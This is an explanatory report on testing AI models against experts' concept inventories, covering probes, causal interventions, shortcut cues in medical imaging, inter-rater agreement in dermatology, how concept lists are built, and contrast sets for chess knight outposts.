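# Testing AI models against the concepts of domain experts

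## What is a concept inventory, and what does it test in a model?

A concept inventory is a list of named concepts, with definitions, that experts in a field consider relevant to a judgement. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models use such lists as targets. They take a model that makes the same judgement as the experts, look inside it for each concept on the list, and test whether the model's answers depend on it. (Education researchers use "concept inventory" for a test that teachers give to students, which is a different thing.)

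Radiologists who grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, usually use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). The grade is based on named findings: joint space narrowing, where the gap between the thigh bone and the shin bone shrinks as cartilage disappears; osteophytes, which are bony spurs at the edges of the joint; and sclerosis, the hardening of the bone under the cartilage. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) turned such findings into a working inventory. It drew on the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large collection of patient data in which readers had scored 18 clinical concepts besides the overall grade. The paper kept ten: joint space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee, plus osteophytes and sclerosis on each side of both bones. It left out cysts, calcium deposits and bone loss.

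Models also grade knees, and they often agree with radiologists. The review *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* reports that a model tested by Vaattovaara and colleagues in 2025 reached a kappa of 0.82 against human readers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The model mostly gives the same grade as the readers, but does it do so because the joint space is narrow, or because of something else in the image that tends to accompany bad knees?

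### Looking for a listed concept

When an X-ray goes into a neural network, each layer computes a long vector of numbers from it. That vector is the layer's activation for the image. The numbers come without labels, so a researcher who wants to find "narrowed joint space" among them needs examples: images that radiologists have marked as showing it, and images they have marked as not showing it. The researcher records the activations for both groups and trains a probe, a simple predictor that reads the concept from the activations while the model itself stays fixed. A closely related tool is the concept direction, a vector in activation space along which images with the concept score higher than images without it. (There are several ways to compute one.)

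The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With three narrowed knees and three normal ones, there are nine pairs, and if the narrowed knee scores higher in eight of them, the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Probes look for concepts that somebody specified in advance, while other methods discover concepts from the activations. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to sort the field's tools. The best-known discovery tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without concept labels, to represent each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. A researcher can then check whether any of those features corresponds to an item on the experts' list.

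*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) applied all of these tools to eleven language models. Its list of concepts was the 17 broad chapters of a standard catalogue of diseases, such as circulatory or respiratory disease, and its examples were 8,617 hospital discharge summaries to which professional coders had assigned diagnoses. Probes reached an average AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of the eleven models. The best single sparse autoencoder feature came fairly close, with 0.80 to 0.92 in one family of models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the other. These concepts are coarse, though, and it is much easier to tell from a model's activations that a summary concerns the heart than to identify a particular finding on which a cardiologist would base a diagnosis.

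### Readable, used, and used as an expert would

A high AUC supports the claim that a concept can be read from the model's activations. The claim that the model's answer depends on the concept is stronger and needs its own evidence, as does the even stronger claim that the model applies the concept as an expert would.

Models represent a lot of information that they don't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a model only represents from information that its later computations use, and cites earlier work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. A probe would detect such properties even if the model didn't use them. To show that a model's answer depends on some information, a researcher has to remove or change that information and see whether the answer changes.

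Probes and interventions can point to very different layers of a model. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a language model handles its conversation partner's expertise when it must infer that expertise from the conversation. Probes read the expertise best at layer 8, but altering the activations there did not change the model's behaviour. The same alteration did change behaviour past the model's midpoint, starting near layer 36, where the expertise was hard to read. The study covered only one model and 28 base conversations, so the exact layers matter less than the finding that such a gap can occur.

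Other papers have also found that a concept can be readable from a model without strongly controlling its behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the category above a term could be read from four models, and whether the directions involved controlled the models' word predictions. The categories were readable in all four, but in Qwen3 14B the directions had only weak control. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for truthfulness into sparse autoencoder features and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe were often the wrong ones to intervene on. Choosing features by how active they were as well as by their alignment flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as choosing by alignment alone.

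For knees, *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing dependence. Its grader receives the X-ray and 50 measurements of joint space, osteophytes and sclerosis that separate modules take from it. The researchers intervened on these inputs rather than on activations read by a probe, but the logic is the same. When they blanked out the joint-space measurements, the share of true grade-4 knees that the model recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share for grade 3 fell from 76% to 19%. Recognition of the low grades held up. Blanking out the sclerosis measurements changed almost nothing.

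The joint-space result is strong evidence that the model depends on joint space, though the size of the effect needs careful interpretation because the numbers were standardised. A zero stands for an average knee, so giving the model an average gap for a ruined joint is bound to lower the grade. The sclerosis result is harder to interpret. Irfan and colleagues see it as clinically sensible, since sclerosis adds little once the joint space has visibly gone. But their sclerosis detector had an AUC of only 0.61, so the grader may not have used those numbers because they were poor. The grader also still had the whole X-ray as input, including any visible sclerosis.

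Now suppose that a model does depend on joint space. It could still apply the concept badly. The gap can look narrow because of the angle of the X-ray beam, and a radiologist who notices the angle will discount it where a model might not. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, offer a formal version of what it would take to rule this out. There are two routes from an X-ray to a grade in human terms. One is to run the model and translate its output. The other is to translate the model's inputs into human concepts and let a person draw the conclusion. If *m* is the model, *h* the person's inference and τ the translation, the requirement is that

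τ(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*))

for every input *x*. Where this holds for some inputs and fails for others, Barbiero and colleagues call the model partially interpretable, and always relative to a particular user.

Checking every input is impossible in practice, because even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. One advantage of an inventory is that it can give an expert far fewer cases to check. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations, which an expert could conceivably work through. Checking only those combinations is enough if the model's answer depends on nothing outside the ten findings, but not otherwise.

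### Kim's two sets

That condition is hard to meet, because a model's concepts need not match those of its users. In a 2022 keynote at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Google interpretability researcher Been Kim drew two overlapping sets, one for what humans can represent and one for what machines can. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that her example from the machine-only region was move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its match against Lee Sedol. The move baffled commentators and turned the game.

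In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which Kim co-wrote, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) put the picture into symbols. If *H* is human knowledge and *M* is machine knowledge, the shared region is *M* ∩ *H*, the human-only region is *H* − *M* and the machine-only region is *M* − *H*. They criticize interpretability research for mostly trying to fit everything in *M* into the shared region. To show that the machine-only region contains useful knowledge, they extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, which had learned without human games, and gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters got better at finding such moves. Many of the concepts were familiar chess ideas combined in ways that go against traditional human principles, so the regions are less clearly separated than the picture suggests.

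An inventory is a sample from *H*, limited to the concepts that experts can put into words and that somebody wrote down. Searching a model for the listed concepts can therefore reveal only what lies in the overlap between *H* and the model's concepts. It can't find an idea that experts don't already have, like the one behind AlphaGo's move 37.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even the concepts humans and machines seem to share will differ on close inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network that tracked the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. They would rather call it something like "sentiment" with a subscript *M* for machine, as a reminder that nobody has established that it means what people mean by the word. They assume that humans and machines conceptualise the world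 differently and do not try to prove it. How far a given concept differs has to be measured case by case. But the warning applies to concept inventories, because a probe takes its name from the experts' list whether or not the name fits.

### Four cases

Kim's picture sorts concepts by who has them. Anyone checking a model against an inventory also needs to know whether the model uses a concept and whether the concept has any valid bearing on the question. A concept can be missing from the inventory even though humans know it. For example, a model can learn to detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Every radiologist knows what a chest drain is, but it isn't on the list of signs because it is a consequence of the diagnosis, and it is a poor guide to patients who haven't been treated yet. A cue like this, which predicts the answer in the data at hand but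 has no valid bearing on the question, is called a shortcut. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical devices are a well-established source of shortcuts, and that tubes and pacemakers are often easier to identify than the disease they accompany and can affect a model's predictions more.

| Case | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listed and used | Joint space narrowing in a knee grader | Irfan and colleagues blanked out the measurement, and recognition of grade 4 fell from 88% to 0% |
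| Listed and unused, or nearly so | Sclerosis in the same grader | Blanking it out lowered agreement with the true grades by only 0.009, from 0.844 to 0.835, though the detector was weak |
| Unlisted and valid | AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess plans | Schut and colleagues found that four grandmasters could learn from them |
| Unlisted and a shortcut | A chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung | Cooke and colleagues report that tubes and other devices can affect predictions more than the disease itself |

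A concept's place in the table depends on the judgement in question. For example, any radiologist would list a lung mass for cancer, but none would list it for a hernia.

### Why accuracy cannot separate them

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 chest X-rays, each from a different patient, and 100 of them show a collapsed lung. Of those 100 patients, 90 are already being treated with a chest drain, and 10 of the other 900 patients also have one. A model that reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects a drain gets 980 images right. A second model, which detects the edge of the collapsed lung, misses 10 cases and raises 10 false alarms, so it also gets 980 right. The two models make the same number of each kind of error, but the drain detector misses all 10 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

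The same holds elsewhere in the table. A model can ignore a listed concept without losing accuracy if another cue correlates with it in the test data. When a model does better than the experts' list would allow, the extra accuracy could come from a valid concept that the experts missed or from a shortcut. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that only produce the same outputs as a model from those that also match its internal steps. Accuracy similarly compares a model's outputs with a radiologist's, but not the steps that led to them.

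Testing on data from another hospital is the standard remedy, and it helps when the shortcut is peculiar to the first hospital, but it can miss shortcuts that are also present in the outside data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found some of these in models trained on positive and negative X-rays from separate collections, and concluded that shortcuts accounted for most of the models' performance. Checking which part of an image matters to a model also has limits. In experiments that covered up parts of medical images, *Mask of Truth* found no sign of a shortcut in the performance figures for glaucoma detection, but warned that a model can focus on the correct region of an eye image without using the correct feature in it.

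Changing one finding at a time reveals more. Cooke and colleagues used an image generator to add a single disease to chest X-rays that had shown none, then ran existing diagnostic models on the results. One of these models, Ark+, had an AUC of 0.93 for fluid around the lungs on real images from the same collection, and it relied on shortcuts less than any other model they tested. But adding a lung mass raised its predictions for every disease in the study, by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of that rise may be legitimate, because radiologists who checked the edited images often saw an enlarged heart that the edit was not meant to add, but an enlarged heart does not explain the higher prediction for hernia.

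## Who should decide which concepts are on the list?

For knees, most of the list already existed because radiologists had named the findings and scored them on thousands of X-rays. In most fields, someone has to write the list. One expert can write it from memory and a textbook. A panel can agree on it in rounds, often using the Delphi method. Members rate each candidate concept anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the ratings and comments, and the members rate again, usually two or three times. Concepts that reach a threshold fixed at the start go on the list. A team can also adopt a professional classification or a curated database. A language model can write the list, or an algorithm can select it from an ontology, which is a catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. An algorithm can also propose concepts for an expert to accept or reject.

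| Who writes the list | Coverage | Definitions | Agreement between labellers | Level of detail | Cost | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | One person's training and habits | Often unwritten | Unknown until a second person labels | Suits the task | Low | A named person |
| A panel in rounds | Broader, but favours what most members already accept | Good if the panel writes them down | Measurable, often poor for fine distinctions | Suits the task | High | A named group with a record of its votes |
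| A classification or database | Very broad | Official, but written for another purpose | Depends on who assigned the codes | Often far too fine | Low to adopt, high to clean | An institution, though not for this use |
| A language model or ontology search | Broad, with gaps that nobody chose | Fluent, sometimes wrong | Consistency is cheap, correctness needs checking | Adjustable | Very low | Nobody, unless the team takes it on |
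| An algorithm proposes, an expert decides | Can include ideas the expert would have missed | The expert has to supply them | Unknown until a second person labels | Adjustable | Moderate | The expert who accepted them |

The panel is probably the best choice for a test whose result will affect patients, mainly because it leaves a record of who disagreed about what. But it is slow, and members who agree that a concept belongs on the list may still disagree about which images show it.

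### How far experts agree

A dermatology list that later datasets have reused comes close to the one-expert case. For *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists picked 48 terms for the shape, size, colour and texture of skin lesions, with the help of a standard textbook. A single dermatologist then labelled 3,886 images. The terms have precise definitions. For example, a plaque is a raised area more than 1 cm across but less than 1 cm high, and a nodule is at least 1 cm high. But the labeller received no detailed definitions, because dermatologists learn the terms in training.

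A second dermatologist, who could see the existing labels, agreed with 97.6% of them. Two others who labelled images from scratch agreed 94% of the time. It is easier to approve an existing label than to choose one unaided. Percentage agreement can also look too high for a long list if it counts the terms that both labellers left out. Suppose that two dermatologists each tick three of the 48 terms for an image and have none in common. They still agree that the other 42 are absent, so their agreement is 87.5%.

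*Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, by Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, measured how well experts agree when they apply a panel's list to images. The list had 31 features of moles and melanomas, taken from a 2016 expert consensus, that doctors look for through a dermoscope, a magnifier with a light. Specialists submitted images as good examples of each feature, and 20 experts annotated them, with five experts per image. Even on these hand-picked examples, agreement was good or excellent for only 14 of the 31 features.

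How bad the rest look depends on the statistic. Readers agreed 92% of the time about peppering, a scattering of fine dots, yet its kappa was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and the trouble lies in the chance term. Suppose that two readers each mark peppering in 96 of 100 images and disagree on eight. Readers who marked images at random at that rate would agree 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of the time, so 92% earns no credit. Gwet's AC, an alternative statistic, puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7% and gives the same two readers 0.91, which is also the value that Liopyris and colleagues report for peppering. By kappa, only two of the 31 features got above 0.4. Where nearly every image shows a concept, or hardly any does, a team should give both statistics along with the raw agreement.

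Other groups of experts agree with each other no better. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) used 200 images, about half of them melanomas. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.3 and 0.5 for most features, but reached 0.55 for shiny white streaks and was only 0.05 for structureless brown areas. Agreement on the same feature also varies between groups. *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six‐Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk*, a study of precancerous mouth tissue, found agreement (Gwet's AC) of 0.29 on loss of cohesion between cells, whereas an earlier study had found 0.69.

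Experts disagree partly because some concepts are divided too finely. The list that Liopyris and colleagues tested had four kinds of pigment network: typical, atypical, delicate and broadened. Raw agreement ranged from 38% to 86% across the four, but it was 100% once the researchers merged them into "network". The experts could all see the network but couldn't agree on its kind. Merging the four makes the label more reliable but less useful, because an atypical network is a warning sign of melanoma and a typical one isn't.

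Discussion improves agreement among experts a little. In a 2013 experiment described in *Actinic keratosis metrics*, twelve dermatologists assessed patches of sun damage on nine patients before and after a consensus discussion. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.06 to 0.54 before the discussion and from 0.12 to 0.66 after it. Experience also improves agreement. In *Interobserver agreement on line-field confocal optical coherence tomography image markers*, three experienced readers agreed with one another more than three novices did on all ten markers studied.

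Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) have since tested how many of the 48 dermatology terms are needed for a diagnosis. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, they pooled 20,411 records from four datasets and predicted one of nine broad disease groups from the concept labels alone. They could drop up to 18 concepts without lowering the AUC, but only eight without lowering average precision. Colours alone did much worse than the full list (0.69 against 0.83), so the variety of concepts matters.

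It would be a mistake to delete those 18 terms from an inventory. Wermelinger and colleagues point out that other concepts can stand in for a missing one, so the order in which terms drop out may be an accident. Nearly three quarters of the records also fell into a single group, inflammatory disease. A sign that hardly moves the average can still decide a rare case. And the list leaves something out: a predictor that used features computed from the images beat one that used the concept labels, 0.89 to 0.86. (How to measure what a list leaves out is a question of completeness.)

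### Why experts cannot always say what they use

Experts often agree on a diagnosis but disagree about the evidence for it. *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (2003) reports on a consensus meeting that dermoscopy experts held over the internet. Their agreement was fair to good for every diagnostic method they tried, but poor for most of the individual criteria. Each expert gave much the same answers on a second look, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The experts may have used the same word for different appearances, or they may have based the diagnosis on something that was not among the criteria.

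The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. People can recognise a face without being able to say how, and a dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles, and later learned which were cancerous, may recognise a melanoma in a similar way. When asked for reasons, the dermatologist may repeat the textbook instead of describing what they actually relied on.

Experts can make tacit knowledge explicit with effort. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, credits the field's progress to "converting gestalt into observable features". But this work takes years, so a list written today will lag behind what good practitioners do. If a model relies on something that isn't on the list, it may have found something experts use but have never named. One remedy is to show experts two similar cases that they diagnose differently and ask what differs. That question tends to be easier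 to answer than "what do you look for?"

### Borrowing a classification

A ready-made classification saves that work, but its categories reflect the purpose it was built for. American hospitals put codes from ICD-10-CM, a catalogue of diagnoses, on their insurance claims. For many injuries, the codes separate active treatment from follow-up care. Insurers need that distinction, but it describes the stage of care rather than the injury. Hospitals also have more reason to code conditions that affect payment, so a missing code is weak evidence that a patient didn't have the disease. Diagnosis codes are safer as labels for broad concepts, such as heart disease of any kind.

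Size is another difficulty. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, combines 190 medical vocabularies, including ICD-10-CM. Its second release of 2025 contains 3.49 million concepts with 17.39 million names, according to *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026). An expert who took ten seconds to decide whether each concept was relevant would need about 9,700 hours, or nearly five working years. UMLS lets users search the vocabularies together but does not reconcile their differences in meaning.

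UMLS also changes twice a year. Zeng and colleagues ran the same software on medical exam questions and changed only the UMLS release. Between a 2020 and a 2021 release, the average number of concepts found per question rose from 57.7 to 71.8, and each later release changed the set of concepts for at least 99.4% of the questions. Yet 84% of the papers they reviewed didn't name the release used. Matching text to concepts is unreliable as well. When Zeng and colleagues checked the concepts that two popular tools had assigned to 40 exam answers, only 36% of one tool's matches and 47% of the other's were correct and informative. A team that borrows from UMLS should take a small part of it, record the release, and have people check the matches.

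### Lists that machines write

Language models can write plausible lists of concepts in seconds. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared such lists with general vocabularies fixed in advance by researchers. On four image models, accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with the fixed vocabularies. The paper attributes the difference to spurious and hallucinated associations in the generated lists. But no expert wrote the fixed vocabularies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a specialist's list would perform.

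In psychiatry, *Interpretable Neuropsychiatric Diagnosis via Concept-Guided Graph Neural Networks* (2025) made a more direct comparison with experts. It used a language model to help build its concepts, then compared the ones its diagnostic model ranked highest with the ones experts selected. For anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, the match for individual patients rose from roughly 47–61% for the top three concepts to 78–81% for the top ten. Longer shortlists overlap more even by chance, so the top-three figures are more informative.

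An algorithm can also choose concepts without a language model writing anything. The algorithm in *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) starts at the top of Wikipedia's category tree and works down. It scores each text on each category by how similar the model's activations are for the two. A subcategory becomes a candidate for the list if its scores vary more across texts than its parent's. After some retraining, a small language model that had to pass its activations through 100 concepts chosen this way classified news articles as accurately as before (about 92%).

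This method has a serious flaw for testing a model against experts, because it uses the model's own activations to choose the concepts. If the model hasn't learned a concept, the scores for that concept may hardly vary, so it never gets on the list and the test misses the failure it should find. Somebody has to choose the concepts without using the model.

The largest machine-made list in this report is Atlas, which the company Guide Labs built to train its language model Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the list was made. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages of text. Software then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the remaining clusters, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732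 concepts.

Madsen and colleagues then checked whether the names meant anything to people, since a language model can give a confident name to a meaningless cluster. Nine people saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, and had to name the concept. In 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that they did not. Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human names 3.50, while names borrowed from neighbouring concepts got 2.72 or less. The machine's lead is more impressive because people had written their names for those word lists and the machine had not.

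But the ratings covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand, and assessed only their names. They don't show whether a cardiologist would want a given concept on a list for reading heart scans. The subjects covered also depend on the source text, and 38% of the concepts fall under science because the documents were about science.

The remaining option is to have an expert decide which of an algorithm's proposed concepts to use. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) generate many possible concepts, discard those that predict the answer poorly, and keep a varied selection of the rest. They tested this method on hospital records of five vital signs. In advance, they defined five concepts, one for each vital sign crossing a danger threshold, and an alarm that went off when at least two thresholds were crossed. The method's 20 single-concept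 proposals included four of the five concepts but missed blood pressure. When it proposed whole sets of concepts, it found the right set within three attempts.

This was an easy test, since each concept was a simple threshold and no clinician helped choose them. Their artificial dataset is more interesting, because seven different sets of concepts explained it equally well. The best versions of the method found six of the seven, and the weakest found one. When several lists predict equally well, someone who knows the subject has to choose between them. That person should write their own list before looking at the proposals, because seeing them first could influence the choice, as it did for the dermatologist who could see the existing labels and agreed with so many of them.

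### Who does the labelling

Even an expert's list needs labelled examples, and a machine is much cheaper here too. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested whether foundation models, large models trained on broad data for many uses, can replace expert labels. They compared labels from three models that handle both images and text with existing human labels for the same concepts. On bird photographs, 97% of the best model's positive labels were right (its precision), and it found 90% of the true cases (its recall). The best model's precision and recall were 69% and 67% on celebrity faces, and 32% and 30% on computer-drawn shapes.

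They also examined concept bottleneck models, which predict the listed concepts and then use those concept scores to predict the answer. Three such models that relied on machine labelling were slightly better at predicting gender from the celebrity faces than one trained on human labels. Their accuracy didn't reveal that their concept scores were very poor, with average AUCs of 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on human labels.

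In April 2025, Debole and colleagues concluded that foundation models were "not yet" an accurate substitute for expert annotation. The labelling models they used were small even then, so the percentages are probably out of date. The concepts were also things like hair colour and bill shape, which a non-specialist can see. The lesson about checking labels directly should still apply.

Medical notes are a closer case. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which deals with a severe form of lung failure, a language model labeled concepts, and the researchers compared its labels for three of them with experts' labels. For pneumonia and cardiac failure, recall was above 0.9, and the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.71 and 0.67. Together, these figures imply that more than four in ten of the pneumonia labels and about half of the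 cardiac failure labels were false alarms, though the paper calls the F1 scores strong. Models can mislabel simple concepts too. In one experiment in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which uses pictures of artificial robots, a small language model was right about whether a robot had knees 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the benchmark's expert.

### Are there words for everything on the list?

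All of these methods assume that the concepts worth testing already have names or could easily get them. Hewitt and colleagues disagree, because familiar words can mislead, as with the "sentiment neuron", and a full account of the model's computation contains too much detail to use. They argue that people need new words with a level of detail between the two, which can be combined with existing language. Chess players, for example, coined "fork" and "pin" because explaining each pattern afresh would take too long.

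Hewitt and colleagues themselves discuss the best reply to their argument. People don't always coin a word when they learn something, because a longer description in existing words often works. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may be possible for any concept, but they object that it would be cumbersome, and invite the reader to imagine talking about houses, or houseboats, without the word "house".

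That concession matters because it turns a claim about what existing words can express into one about how efficiently they express it. Inefficient entries are acceptable in an inventory, where an entry can run to a paragraph with twenty example images. Their demonstration fits the weaker claim too. They trained a language model to use new words for the length and diversity of its responses, both of which ordinary English can describe.

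Some of the argument still holds. Saying that something "may be possible" doesn't prove it, and the grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's ideas learned them from board positions, so examples may sometimes have to do what a definition can't. But a new word doesn't guarantee a shared concept. Researchers keep coining terms in dermoscopy, and for one recent term, blue-black pigmentation, Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues found a kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.18. Whether several people pick out the same cases, given the same definition and examples, matters more than whether an entry has a short name.

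### A procedure

A team with access to a few experts could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the exact judgement that the list is for. "Grade this knee" and "decide whether this patient needs surgery" call for different lists.
2. Collect candidates from textbooks, from a small part of a classification (noting the release), and from pairs of similar cases that experts judge differently. Each expert writes a list before seeing any machine's proposals, and the model under test has no part in this.
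3. Have a panel rate the candidates anonymously in two or three rounds, and keep the votes. A concept that only a minority supports goes on a separate list of disputed concepts, with the minority's reasons. It may be a mistake, or it may be something that the other members haven't learned to see yet.
4. Define each concept in a sentence or two, with clear examples, borderline examples and a note of what doesn't count.
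5. Ask at least three people to label the same trial cases independently. For each concept, report the raw agreement, kappa, Gwet's AC and how common the concept was.
6. Ask the labellers why they differed. If one of them overlooked the feature, training may help. If they all saw it and called it different things, the definition needs work, or two concepts need merging. Keep the original fine-grained labels in case the merger turns out to be a bad idea.
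7. Store every person's answer, not just the majority's. A feature that three of five readers saw goes into the data as three of five, along with who the readers were and how experienced they are. Use separate entries for "absent", "can't tell" and "nobody looked", because a caption that doesn't mention a scar is not a finding that there was none.
8. Give the list a version number and a named owner, and freeze it before anyone tests the model. Later additions go into a new version, so that nobody can quietly fit the list to what the model turned out to use.

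## How is each concept turned into contrasting examples?

Once a team has fixed its list of concepts, it needs a contrast set for each one, made up of examples with the concept and examples without it that differ in little else. A probe picks up whatever separates the two groups, so any other difference between them becomes part of what it measures. Building a contrast set takes many decisions, even in chess, where the rules are exact. For example, players don't fully agree on what counts as a knight outpost.

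### A definition that a labeller can apply

An outpost is an advanced square from which the opponent can't easily drive a piece away. Chess.com's article *Outpost* places it on the fourth rank (row) or beyond, counting from the player's side, and lists three conditions that hold "usually, but not necessarily": one of the player's pawns guards the square, no enemy pawn can attack it, and no enemy piece of equal value can easily challenge the piece on it.

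A labeller needs a stricter rule than one that relies on "usually" and "easily". Suppose a white pawn on e4 guards a white knight on d5. Black's pawns move down the board and capture diagonally, so a black pawn on c6 would attack the knight, and one on c7 could attack it after moving one square. The rule should therefore require that Black has no pawn above the knight on either neighbouring file (column). A program that tests only whether a black pawn attacks the knight now would miss the pawn on c7. Code in a chess programming forum thread, where a user called Gab asks for help with scoring outposts, includes a test of this kind.

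Some positions are borderline. In a famous game of the 1985 World Championship, Garry Kasparov kept a knight on d3 for 18 moves with no pawn guarding it, and Chess.com counts it as an outpost. In the forum thread *A question about Outpost Knights / Bishops*, one engine author gives a separate bonus for a "semi" outpost, where an enemy pawn could attack the knight if another pawn weren't blocking its way. It is sensible to train only on positions that meet the strict rule or clearly fail it, and to put the borderline ones in a separate group that the finished probe can score. The definition also has to specify whether the knight must already be on the square or only be able to get there next move.

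### Positives and near misses

The 100 positions listed under "Knight Outposts" in the Strategic Test Suite can't all be used as positive examples of an outpost. The suite is a collection of 1,500 chess positions, sorted by theme to test chess programs, and "Knight Outposts" is a shortened title. As swami, one of the compilers, explained in *STS (v3.0)* (2009), the set also covers centralization and repositioning. The solution is always a knight move, but the knight may be occupying a weak square, heading for the centre or stepping back to find a better route. In six of the 100 positions, the best move puts the knight on its own back rank, far from any outpost.

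Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used this set to look for knight outposts in a model that plays at grandmaster level. They recorded the activations for the model's chosen move. A strong model will often choose the knight move in the positive examples, so a probe could do well by detecting knight moves rather than outposts, unless a knight move is also best in many of the negative examples.

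Negatives drawn at random from ordinary games make this kind of mistake likely. Suppose every positive and 10% of the random negatives have a white knight on the fifth rank or beyond. A probe that detects only such a knight will score each positive above 90% of the negatives and equal to the rest. With a tie counted as half a win, its AUC is 0.95, although it has no information about pawns. If every negative also has such a knight, the same probe's AUC is 0.5.

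Near misses, which break one condition and keep the others, are more useful. Starting from the knight on d5, a team could look for or construct positions like these:

- Black has a pawn on c7 instead of a7, so it can drive the knight away.
- White's pawn is on e3 instead of e4, so it no longer guards the knight.
- A black knight on f6 can simply take the white one.
- A white bishop stands on d5 instead of the knight. It has an outpost, but not a knight outpost.

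The AUC for each kind of near miss is worth reporting separately, because a probe that fails only on the c7-pawn near misses has probably learned something like "a well-guarded knight".

### What to match and what to leave alone

The two groups should also match on things the definition doesn't mention, such as whose turn it is, how many pieces are left and whether the game comes from people or engines. It is harder to decide how to treat the concept's consequences. *Outpost* cites the chess writer Jeremy Silman's estimate that an established knight on the sixth rank is worth about a rook. White will therefore tend to have the better position in the positive examples, and a probe might detect only that White is winning.

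Matching positions on a chess engine's evaluation removes one difference between the examples but creates another. If White has an outpost and still stands no better than in the matched negative, something else must be wrong with White's position. White may be a pawn down, for example, and the probe could detect the missing pawn instead of the outpost. A team could build one set that matches on evaluation and another that doesn't, and be suspicious of a probe that works on only one of them.

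### Splitting the data

Kasparov's knight stayed on d3 for 18 moves, which gives roughly 36 positions that differ very little. A random split would put some of them in the training data and others in the test data, and a probe could pass the test by recognising the game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes removing duplicate positions, but this still leaves positions one move apart. It counts its data in unique positions rather than games, with 100,000 for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing for concepts with a continuous value. Another chess study, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), sampled a tenth of the positions from its programs' self-play games, which leaves fewer near-identical positions. The safest course is to keep each game entirely on one side of the split. For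 X-rays, this would mean keeping all images from the same patient, and ideally the same hospital, on one side.

Even then, the training and test data both reflect the habits of whoever collected them, so a team also needs a shifted test set, where the concept appears outside its usual surroundings. Lomasov and colleagues made one from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings don't help. Strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 83.60% to 72.36%, and a logistic probe's fell from 79.60% to 67.92%.

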